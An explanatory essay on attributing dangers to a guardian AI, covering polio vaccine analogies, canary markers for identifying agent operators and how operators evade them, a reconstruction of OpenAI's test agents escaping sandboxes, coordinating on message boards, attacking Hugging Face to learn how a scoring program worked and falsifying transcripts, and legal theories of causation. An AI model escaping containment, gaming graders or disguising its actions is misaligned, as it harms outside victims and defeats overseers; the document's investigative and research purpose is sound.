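Molodecky and Sutter, whose evaluation GPEI commissioned, conclude that "the switch was a failure". In the eight years after it, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with about 300 children in 15 countries over a similar period before. GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks. Sutter had previously written an article for GPEI, headlined *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, which praised the speed and scale of the changeover. In the later evaluation, he and Molodecky argue that the switch should be judged on its outcome.

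The genetic evidence shows that the viruses descend from the vaccine, and that many descend from doses health workers gave to stop earlier outbreaks. Without those doses, these particular viruses would not have existed, but that does not by itself show that GPEI gave too much vaccine.

But Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame the failure to stop outbreaks once they had begun. They say the campaigns were too small, too late and too poor in quality. The contributing causes they list include a limited stockpile of the emergency vaccine, and delays while countries waited for a safer vaccine and worried about the risks of the existing one. On this view, a larger and faster response would have meant less polio, even though it would have used more of the vaccine that the outbreaks came from.

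Type 2 immunity also fell after the switch. *Seroprevalence of poliovirus antibodies in Nigeria* reports tests on stored blood from a 2018 survey of children in five Nigerian states. It found type 2 antibodies in 93.8% of those aged two to nine, most of whom were old enough to have had the earlier vaccine, but in only 55.6% of those under two. The younger children also had lower rates for types 1 and 3, so age explains part of the difference, but the gap was much larger for type 2.

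Macklin and colleagues call GPEI's position "paradoxical" because it needed the emergency vaccine to control outbreaks, but the vaccine was also causing new ones. The virus's genetic sequence doesn't show whether more doses would have helped or harmed. To judge that, someone would have to estimate how far the earlier outbreaks would have spread without the campaigns.

The marker also gives no sign of the decision to withdraw the routine vaccine. If a child caught the virus because the withdrawal had left her without immunity, investigators could use the marker to trace her virus to somebody's vaccine dose, but not to link her infection to the withdrawal. A guardian AI that caused a danger by removing a protection would be just as hard to identify from a marker.

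*Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* describes a new type 2 vaccine, first used in March 2021, that is less likely to mutate into a dangerous form. Vaccine-derived polio is still more common than wild polio. The Independent's *Malawi vaccinates a new generation of children against polio* cites a WHO report of 151 vaccine-derived cases in 13 countries between January and October 2025, and 38 wild cases, all in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* gives 183 detections of all kinds in WHO's African region from January to July 2026, including 133 of outbreak viruses derived from the type 2 vaccine. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* gives 2028 as the current target for stopping type 2 outbreaks.

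### Planted markers for AI agents

The poliovirus had a readable marker that nobody designed, but AI agents usually leave nothing comparable. Someone who receives threatening messages from an agent can't tell whose agent it is. The company that hosts the agent's language model logs the account behind each request, but it can't see what the agent does elsewhere and has no quick way to find the right session among all the others.

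In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this problem agent attribution, which they define as finding the operator that deployed an agent, starting from an observed interaction. They argue that watermarks in a model's text do not solve it, because a watermark can at best identify the model, which many customers share. Their method instead sends a marker from the victim's side into the model company's logs.

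A marker called a canary can help link an agent to an account. Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's support staff. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code in the next reply. When the agent passes the reply to its language model, the code enters the log of the company running the model. The investigator gives that company the code and the approximate time, and the company searches the sessions active then. If one contains the code, the company can look up the account that session belongs to.

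An exact code is very unlikely to turn up by chance, and in the tests the search found every code that had reached the model. But ordinary processing can remove a code before it reaches the model, for example when an agent summarises a web page. A malicious operator can also remove codes by having a program rewrite everything the agent reads.

For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use canaries based on the meaning or style of a text. In a conversation, these might be the caller's mood, a topic or a habit of speech. Each is common, so the investigator secretly picks several from a long list and works them into the content. The company uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them. The operator may know the whole list but not which ones were picked. The canaries are also meant to be things the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less effective.

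The team tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and an agent that solved hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five planted properties. The company had to find three of them in a conversation and four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
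| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list and changed every listed property it found. Most searches of conversations then failed, because conversations are short and express each property in few places. Planting nine properties instead of five helped a great deal, and the company then found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. This rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, details a scammer would probably need.

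Even a low error rate produces many false matches when the search covers many conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting with nine properties reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for people to review.

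The tests also leave some doubt about the high success rates. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have given the classifier more text to analyze, and the team did not compare samples of equal length. The error rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. No model company took part using its real logs.

The method works only if the agent uses a model hosted by a company that keeps logs and searches them honestly, so it can't identify an operator who runs a model on their own computers. The investigator also has to get the agent to read the canary, which is easy if the agent answers messages and harder if nobody knows where it will go next. And the account holder may not be the person who caused the harm. A web page with hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and the search would then identify the agent's owner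 rather than whoever wrote the page.

Operators of a guardian AI could adapt Chocron and colleagues' method to check whether the guardian caused its own alarm, though the study did not test a guardian AI. When the guardian reported an intruder, the operators could plant a code where the intruder would read it and search the guardian's own logs first. If the code appeared in the log of another copy of the guardian, that copy would be the intruder. The operators would not need an outside company if they kept complete logs of what every copy read.

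### Motives leave no marker

A marker reaches the danger only if something copies it along the way. Hackers can copy a key, and a virus copies its own genes, but people angered by an action need not copy any part of it. In the grid example, the hackers provoked by the seizure (S) could attack with tools they had written years earlier, and nothing in those tools would point to the seizure.

The single gateway (G) is easier to trace. If the guardian had issued a unique password for the gateway and the hackers used it to get in, the password would connect the attack to G. An investigator who relied on markers would then discover that the guardian had opened a weakness, but would miss the provocation. If the hackers had not used a password issued by the guardian, the investigator would find no marker, and the operators might wrongly treat that as proof that the guardian had nothing to do with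 the attack.

The guardian could put a unique reference number in the notice it sends when it seizes a server. If that number appeared in the hackers' messages just before they began planning, it would show that they had read the notice, though they might have attacked the grid even without the notice.

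## How was the attack on Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's own agents?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, although nobody had planted a marker in them. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack.

OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to choose suitable safeguards. This one, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent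 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, most running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The danger arose from tests intended as a safety measure. Like the polio programme, OpenAI had to find out whether it had caused a threat that others had reported.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

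Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, noticed the attack when several alerts together pointed to a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system working from many short-lived sandboxes.

To find out what this system had done, the company's staff used their own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A guardian AI's operators could have the same problem if safety filters block the only models able to analyze a large log.

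A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. According to the extracts in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, at an average of nearly three a minute.

The agents had taken over an outside sandbox, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It then reconstructed the attack by matching the commands in those logs with entries in its own.

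The total leaves out anything Hugging Face could not recover. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company deciphered most of these. The total is also a poor measure of harm, since Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face also had to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity.

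These records led back to the outside sandbox, whose owner had nothing to do with the attack. If the trace had stopped there, Modal or its customer might have taken the blame. Forlini reports that Hugging Face later edited its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It thought the model could be either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight one with no restrictions. It did not mention the possibility of a developer testing its own models with safeguards turned off. But it had noticed that the attacker's software looked like a security research tool, which turned out to be close to the truth.

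### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure. OpenAI says in its August technical report that it was asking as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face had by then extracted identifying details of the attack from its logs. If OpenAI had asked for these details and searched its own network for them, it might have found the connection three days earlier, but it had no particular reason to suspect itself.

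At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about unusual use of access rights on its network. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that evening. They did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents' actions against its network, which set off this alert, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

The two investigations met because the agents had kept files from both activities in the same account at a storage company, which OpenAI does not name. The agents had found a leaked password for the account and used the account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's responders traced one of the agents' files to it and preserved files from it. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials, passwords or keys that give access to its systems, among the preserved files. This resembles King and Chen's suggestion to trace several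 dangers back separately and look for where the paths overlap.

When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this exchange as his favourite detail because OpenAI discovered that it was responsible while trying to warn the victim. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had found the same storage account and the host name, or network address, of OpenAI's package server.

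Each of these matches could mislead an investigator who had nothing else:

| Match | How it could have arisen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials | It was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so it might have replaced some that nobody had stolen |
| Both companies found the same storage account | The password had leaked, so unrelated intruders could have used the account |
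| Hugging Face found the host name of OpenAI's server | An attacker could have planted it to implicate OpenAI |

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking those same two credentials, which weakens the first alternative. The three matches together are also hard to explain unless a single group of agents was behind both cases. Two unrelated intruders would have needed the same stolen credentials and the same borrowed account, and one of them would have had to leave OpenAI's host name behind.

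The host name was the most useful clue to the owner because it belonged to one company's server. Like the mutations in the poliovirus, it was a marker that nobody had designed. It probably meant little to Hugging Face until OpenAI called. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI could also check the conclusion against transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning. Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions well enough to help identify the attacker, but it was most likely wrong about the motive. It had inferred from its own evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to about 1,300 transcripts, found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. The agents feared that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face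 mainly to learn how the program worked.

### Following the chain back to May

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package server for months before they attacked Hugging Face. The table starts with the attack and works backwards.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents take over parts of Hugging Face's systems | The attack itself |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them where other agents can read them | Direct: the agents used exposed credentials in the attack |
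| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet and start a new message board on the package server | Direct: they coordinated the attack on this board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | Direct: the attacking agents were running in these tests |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes the server. OpenAI finds that agents had gained control of it, and rebuilds it | The same server, but agents later got out by a different route |
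| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using the server as a message board. They let it continue | An earlier run of the same test |
| 11 June | OpenAI begins training the model that later led the attack | Direct for the model; uncertain for what it learned from the first message board |
| 26 May | Other agents use exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face | OpenAI has found no evidence of any |
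| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file, and a message board develops | Possible, through training |

The message board that the agents used in July was different from the one in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, explains that rebuilding the server erased the first board. The agents created another within days, using a new method. An agent that read the server after the rebuild therefore could not have received any message directly from the old board.

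The first board may still have influenced the second through training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the old board and reach the internet through the server. According to Willison's timeline, drawn from a talk by OpenAI staff, the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that agents sometimes improvised ways to communicate and that training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them in July. That is plausible, but the link is weaker than the one between the resumed tests and the attack, because an agent could have thought of leaving a note without such training, as one already had in May.

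It is also hard to say when the chain began. Willison's timeline starts with a training run on 7 May. The next day, an agent that could not open some online documents attacked the package server and happened to leave a file on it. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks after the talk, lists a file from 20 April as the first that OpenAI knows agents wrote to the server, but that date doesn't firmly mark the origin of the attack either.

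On 26 May, during what OpenAI says was unrelated research, its agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, used them to create a private dataset on the site, and set up a small program there to relay their requests to the internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, although it looks like an earlier stage of it. By Willison's dates, the model that led the attack had not yet begun training.

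OpenAI's finding doesn't rule out a connection. The first message board existed until July, so information from May could have reached the new model during its training. OpenAI would also benefit from a short chain of events, and the outside investigators did not examine what happened in May. But the shared owner and target aren't enough to connect the two episodes. Evidence that the later agents read a message about the May activity would be much stronger.

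A later incident is a clearer example of one group of agents' actions helping another. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had made and left on the package server, including a key for creating administrator credentials. They used it to regain control of the server. Investigators could trace the link between the two groups through this stored material, although the earlier agents had not given the later ones a reason to use it. This happened on OpenAI's network six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so it could not have caused the attack.

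### Which earlier events did the attack depend on?

OpenAI's investigation establishes the order of events and some of the links between them, but does not determine which events were necessary for the attack. The answers here are untested inferences from the published accounts.

The attack most clearly depended on OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests. If the tests had stayed suspended on 7 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running, though a later test might still have led to a similar attack.

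The attack probably did not depend on the server crash of 4 July, although the crash also came before it and led to the rebuild and the resumption. The crash may even have delayed the attack. Without it, the tests might have continued with the old message board and the control over the server that agents had already gained, and an attack could have come sooner.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats it as a missed warning. The article treats an internal team's discovery a month earlier, that an agent was using the board and that agents were getting onto the internet, the same way. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it says they "should" have.

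Only stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI did considerably more on 5 and 6 July, when it took the server offline, removed a shared password, blocked the flaw it knew about and erased the message board, yet the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI could have prevented the attack if it had responded to the alert by suspending all such tests until it understood how the agents were communicating. Whether the June decision made a difference therefore depends on what OpenAI would have done instead, as with the value 0 in the grid example.

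The attack probably did not depend on the note of 12 May. Even if the agent that wrote it had given up on its missing file, another could have left a similar note, because the server let thousands of agents write where others could read. That shared access matters more than any single message, since removing it would also have removed the July board.

Even the July board may have been necessary only for an attack of that size. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that found the working credentials on 10 July was also the first to get Hugging Face's servers to expose private data. It might have managed this alone, although it may already have learned something useful from the others. Hundreds of agents would hardly have joined in without a way to communicate. An investigator who asks what caused "the attack" should first decide whether that means any intrusion or the one involving 700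 agents.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the missing safeguards mattered. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the test included the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. This is close to rerunning the agents with one condition changed, and it suggests that the attack depended heavily on the stripped-down setup. It doesn't show that the safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if only a small fraction of them had compromised outside infrastructure, one could have got out and told the rest.

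OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. That is probably true, but the responders of 27 June also had an alert. The alert would have made a difference only if the security team had responded by stopping the agents.

The choice of tasks probably also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents with an impossible task had more reason to look for a way to cheat, and they tended to work longer, so they had more time to find the board. If all the tasks had been solvable, far fewer agents would probably have looked for a way to cheat.

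### Differences from a guardian AI

OpenAI had asked these agents to exploit software flaws. They were not guardians, since detecting dangers was not their task, and the victim, Hugging Face, reported the danger. OpenAI was closer to a guardian in purpose because it ran the tests to prevent harm, but it is a company with human staff who could question what its systems were doing.

OpenAI, rather than the agents themselves, traced the attack. It could stop the agents, preserve their files and compare findings with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still took about a week to learn of the breach. A guardian AI tracing its own actions would be both the suspect and the keeper of the evidence. In this case, some of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts to fool the scoring program, and Wijk and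 colleagues found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

The chain was also unusually easy to follow because nearly every decision that led to the attack was made either by OpenAI's staff or by agents whose reasoning OpenAI had recorded. The hackers in the grid example would not leave the guardian's operators a record of their reasoning.

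## Would the danger have arisen without the guardian?

Asking whether agents would have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had not resumed its tests applies the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law, the law of compensation for harm. For a guardian AI, the question is whether the reported danger would have arisen without a particular action by the guardian.

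To run the test in a structural causal model, an investigator changes the variable for the action and works out whether the danger still occurs. In the grid example, the first group attacks if the guardian seizes its servers (A = S), and the second attacks if it is ready and the first has not attacked (B = R and not A). The danger occurs if either group attacks and the single gateway is in place (D = (A or B) and G).

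| What the investigator changes | No second group (R = 0) | Second group ready (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The first group attacks: D = 1 | The first group attacks: D = 1 |
| The guardian leaves the servers alone (S = 0) | Nobody attacks: D = 0 | The second group attacks: D = 1 |
| The substations keep separate controls (G = 0) | The first group attacks, but not the whole grid: D = 0 | The first group attacks, but not the whole grid: D = 0 |
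| Both | Nobody attacks: D = 0 | The second group attacks, but not the whole grid: D = 0 |

If there is no second group, the seizure and the gateway are both but-for causes, since removing either one removes the danger. If a second group is ready, only the gateway is a but-for cause, because the second group would replace the first.

This result is strange. The hackers attacked because the guardian seized their servers, and their attack endangered the grid, yet the seizure fails the test because a second group was waiting to attack. The hackers' attack also fails the test, because if A is set to 0 by hand, the second group attacks instead. A defender of the guardian could use the test to argue that the seizure had nothing to do with the danger, but the same argument would excuse the hackers.

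The test also counts too many things as causes. The encyclopedia points out that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity. It also cites a court case in which a railway delayed a train, and a flood hit the train much later and further down the line. Without the delay there would have been no damage, but few people would say the delay caused it. A guardian that acts often will be a but-for cause of many such coincidences.

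### Preemption and overdetermination

*Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) reports that people have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test gives wrong answers when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the outcome before the backup can.

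In another version, Billy lets Suzy throw first and would have thrown only if she had not. In the grid example with a second group ready, the seizure corresponds to Suzy's throw and the second group to Billy. Hitchcock calls this early preemption because the backup stops before the outcome occurs. When Billy's rock is already in the air, the preemption is late. Late preemption leaves more evidence for an investigator. If the second group had also attacked and found the substations already down, logs might contain a record of the attempt, but a group that never attacked may leave no sign that it was ready.

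Overdetermination is a related problem, in which two causes operate together and each would have been enough. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither fire passes the but-for test, so the test implies that nothing caused the destruction. According to the encyclopedia, courts reject this conclusion, and if two people each culpably started one of the fires, courts hold both liable. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, courts hold only the person who started the fire that arrived first liable.

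A guardian could overdetermine a danger by itself. Suppose it seizes both groups' servers and each group attacks in response. If it had seized only one group's servers, that group would still have attacked and endangered the whole grid, so an investigator who tests the actions one at a time would conclude that neither seizure mattered. The danger disappears only when both seizures are left out. The investigator therefore needs to test combinations of the guardian's actions as well as single ones, although the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of actions.

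One way to save the but-for test is to describe the outcome more precisely. A court can ask whether the house would have burned down at that time and in that manner, rather than whether it would have burned down at all. In the grid example, the second group would presumably have attacked at a different time with different tools, so this particular danger would not have occurred without the seizure. But according to the encyclopedia, a sufficiently precise description makes everything a cause of everything else. If a routine scan by the guardian slowed the gateway by a second, the scan would also count as a cause, because it changed exactly how the attack unfolded.

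A more modest question is whether the guardian's act brought the harm forward. If the second group would have attacked a month later without the seizure, the operators lost a month in which they might have replaced the gateway. That is worth knowing whether or not the seizure counts as a cause.

### The NESS test

Some lawyers prefer the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event passes if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event. There may be other sufficient sets for the same outcome.

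Both of the merging fires are causes under this test. Each fire, together with a house that can burn, is enough to destroy the house, and without that fire the rest of the set is not enough. In the grid example, the seizure and the gateway form a sufficient set, because the seizure leads the first group to attack and the gateway spreads the danger. The gateway alone is not enough, so the seizure passes the test even when a second group is ready. The gateway passes too.

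The difficulty is the word "sufficient". The gateway and the second group's readiness together guarantee a grid-wide danger, since either the first group attacks or the second one does. Without that readiness, the gateway does not guarantee the danger. On this reading, the test counts the second group's readiness as a cause even though that group did not attack. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern made this kind of complaint in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), where he argued that the NESS test looks formal but never defines sufficiency, and that a definition needs causal models.

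Wright's answer is to distinguish conditions from which the outcome follows logically from conditions that produce it through causal laws. Beckers (2020) translates this answer into structural equations in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. A causal law contributes only if all its conditions were actually met. The law that would connect the second group's readiness to the danger also requires the first group not to attack. The first group did attack, so the second group's readiness did not contribute to the danger. All the conditions were met for the laws that connect the seizure to the first group's attack and that attack to the danger.

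Beckers made this translation although Wright had told him that he was "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation". Beckers thinks Wright rejects too much, and argues that an equation can represent a causal law whether or not one defines causes by what would have happened without them.

### Halpern's 2015 definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl instead kept the but-for question but let people ask it under changed circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw can count as a cause. The same reasoning could also make Billy's throw a cause, and Halpern and Pearl needed complicated restrictions to prevent that.

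*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced those restrictions with a simpler rule. While changing the suspected cause, an investigator may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. The table applies the definition's three clauses to the seizure when a second group is ready.

| Clause | What it requires | The seizure when R = 1 |
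|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The suspected cause and the outcome both happened | S = 1 and D = 1 |
| AC2 | For some other value of the suspected cause, and with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values, the outcome does not occur | Hold B at 0 and set S to 0. Then A = 0, so D = (0 or 0) and 1 = 0 |
| AC3 | No smaller part of the suspected cause meets the other two clauses | S is a single event, so there is nothing to leave out |

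The seizure is therefore an actual cause of the danger. AC3 matters when the suspected cause combines several events. Without it, Halpern says, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The calculation holds B at 0, even though the second group would have attacked if the first had not, because the seizure affects the danger by two routes. It provokes the first group, and by doing so it keeps the second group from attacking. These effects cancel out in the but-for test. Holding B at its actual value blocks the route through the second group, so the calculation shows what the seizure did through the first.

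The same method works for the late version of the rock-throwing case. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so an investigator can hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hit the bottle and holding other facts fixed would not make his throw matter. The second group's readiness is also not a cause of the grid-wide danger, because changing R makes no difference when the first group attacks, whatever else is held fixed.

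Every but-for cause is also an actual cause under this definition, because the set of variables to hold fixed can be empty. The gateway therefore counts with or without a second group. (Strictly, Halpern allows only endogenous variables as causes. A careful modeller would give S and G equations that copy their values from outside the model, which would not change the results.)

### Where the definitions disagree

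The definitions give different results in cases of overdetermination. Suppose the second group attacks at the same time as the first, for its own reasons. The seizure passes the NESS test, and it is also a cause under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, which allow an investigator to imagine that the second group did not attack. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the seizure is not a cause by itself, because the second group did attack and the investigator can't assume otherwise. Only the seizure and the second attack together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". He suggests that people often mean such parts when they speak of causes, so an investigator who uses his definition should report them too.

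Another of his examples is more troubling for a guardian AI. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because if the poisoning is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. But the only danger the bodyguard protected the victim from was one he had set off himself.

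The but-for test handles the antidote case better than Halpern's definition does. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Similarly, a guardian might seize a server, provoke the server's owners into attacking, and stop the attack with passwords it found there. If the guardian then claimed that the seizure had saved the grid, Halpern's definition would support the claim, while the but-for test would not.

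Halpern's remedy is to ignore circumstances that are much less normal than what actually happened, such as an assassin adding the poison even though the antidote is missing. But his verdict on the grid example also relies on odd circumstances, in which neither group acts, though the second is ready to. One could reply that leaving a power grid alone is normal and poisoning coffee is not. That seems reasonable, but the verdict then depends on a judgement about what is normal as well as on the equations. Hitchcock concludes the same about remedies of this kind.

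Preemption has caused trouble for some definitions of causation. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens combined the NESS test with a condition that the event made a difference. Roughly, the seizure would count as a cause only if leaving the servers alone would not also have produced the danger. With a second group ready, leaving the servers alone would have produced the danger, so the seizure would not count. Beckers regards such results as a mistake, and his 2020 paper weakens the condition to avoid them.

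*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) derives twelve definitions of causation from the idea behind the NESS test. One is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, and Beckers recommends another. He argues that examples alone will never settle which definition is right, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is right. An investigator who reports that a guardian "caused" a danger should therefore say which definition the report uses and whether the others give the same answer.

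### The choice of variables

The answer can change even when everyone uses the same definition. Suppose a modeller replaces A and B in the grid example with a single variable, T, for who attacks. T is 1 for the first group, 2 for the second and 0 for nobody, and a grid-wide danger arises if T is not 0 and the gateway is in place. With a second group ready to attack, this model fits everything that happened and makes the same prediction as the original model about what would have happened without the seizure.

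Under Halpern's definition, however, the seizure is not a cause by itself. Setting S to 0 changes T from 1 to 2, and the danger remains. Holding T at its actual value of 1 doesn't remove the danger either, because then the first group attacks whatever the guardian does. Only the seizure and the second group's readiness together are a cause, so the guardian's action has the same status as the readiness of people who did nothing.

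The original model seems better because T combines the decisions of two unrelated groups in one equation. But separate variables don't always give the more sensible answer. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for the track, but it is if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", because an investigator can then hold "went left" at 0.

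A defender of the guardian could say that the seizure was like the switch because an attack was coming and the guardian affected only who carried it out. An accuser could answer that the engineer redirected a train that was already moving, whereas the seizure set off an attack that nobody had begun. The accuser seems to have the better argument, but the equations for the two cases have almost the same form, so someone has to know what the groups were doing to tell the cases apart.

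A modeller can also make a cause disappear by adding a variable. In the case where both groups attack at once, the modeller could add C for "the first group attacks and the second does not". The equation D = (B or C) and G then gives a grid-wide danger in the same circumstances as the original equation. C is 0 because both groups attacked. If an investigator holds C at 0, the danger depends on the second group's attack alone, and the seizure is not even part of a cause.

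Halpern gives a similar example with lightning and a match, and defends the result by arguing that adding such a variable shows what the modeller cares about. That defence is fair when the modeller is neutral, but a guardian's operators may not be, and they could add C to blame the second group. One safeguard is to choose the variables before working out who caused what. Another is to repeat the calculation in several reasonable models and report any that give different results.

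### What "without the guardian" means

Imagining that an action didn't happen also requires deciding what would have happened instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns because there isn't one available. To apply the but-for test, a court has to imagine that the defendant did not destroy it. The life preserver might then have been on deck, or heavy seas might have destroyed it. Even if it had been on deck, nobody knows whether anyone would have thrown it in time.

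So far, S = 0 has meant that the guardian left the servers alone. An investigator could instead compare the seizure with the usual response to suspected hackers, or with the guardian's best available response. Suppose that operators usually block a suspect group's servers from the grid's network, and that this would have angered the first group just as much. Suppose also that the guardian could have left the servers alone and quietly repaired a flaw in the gateway that both groups needed.

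| What replaces the seizure | Is the seizure a but-for cause if R = 0? | Is it one if R = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| No action: the guardian leaves the servers alone | Yes, because nobody attacks | No, because the second group attacks |
| The usual action: it blocks the servers | No, because the first group attacks anyway | No, because the first group attacks anyway |
| The best available action: it repairs the flaw | Yes, because no attack can succeed | Yes, because no attack can succeed |

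Halpern's definition requires only that some other value of S would have avoided the danger, so the modeller chooses the comparison by choosing which values S can take. If those values include repairing the flaw, the seizure is a but-for cause in both cases. The more values the modeller includes, the more likely it is that one of them would have avoided the danger.

The options available to others also matter, at least under the earlier versions of the definition. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if the larger one could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing.

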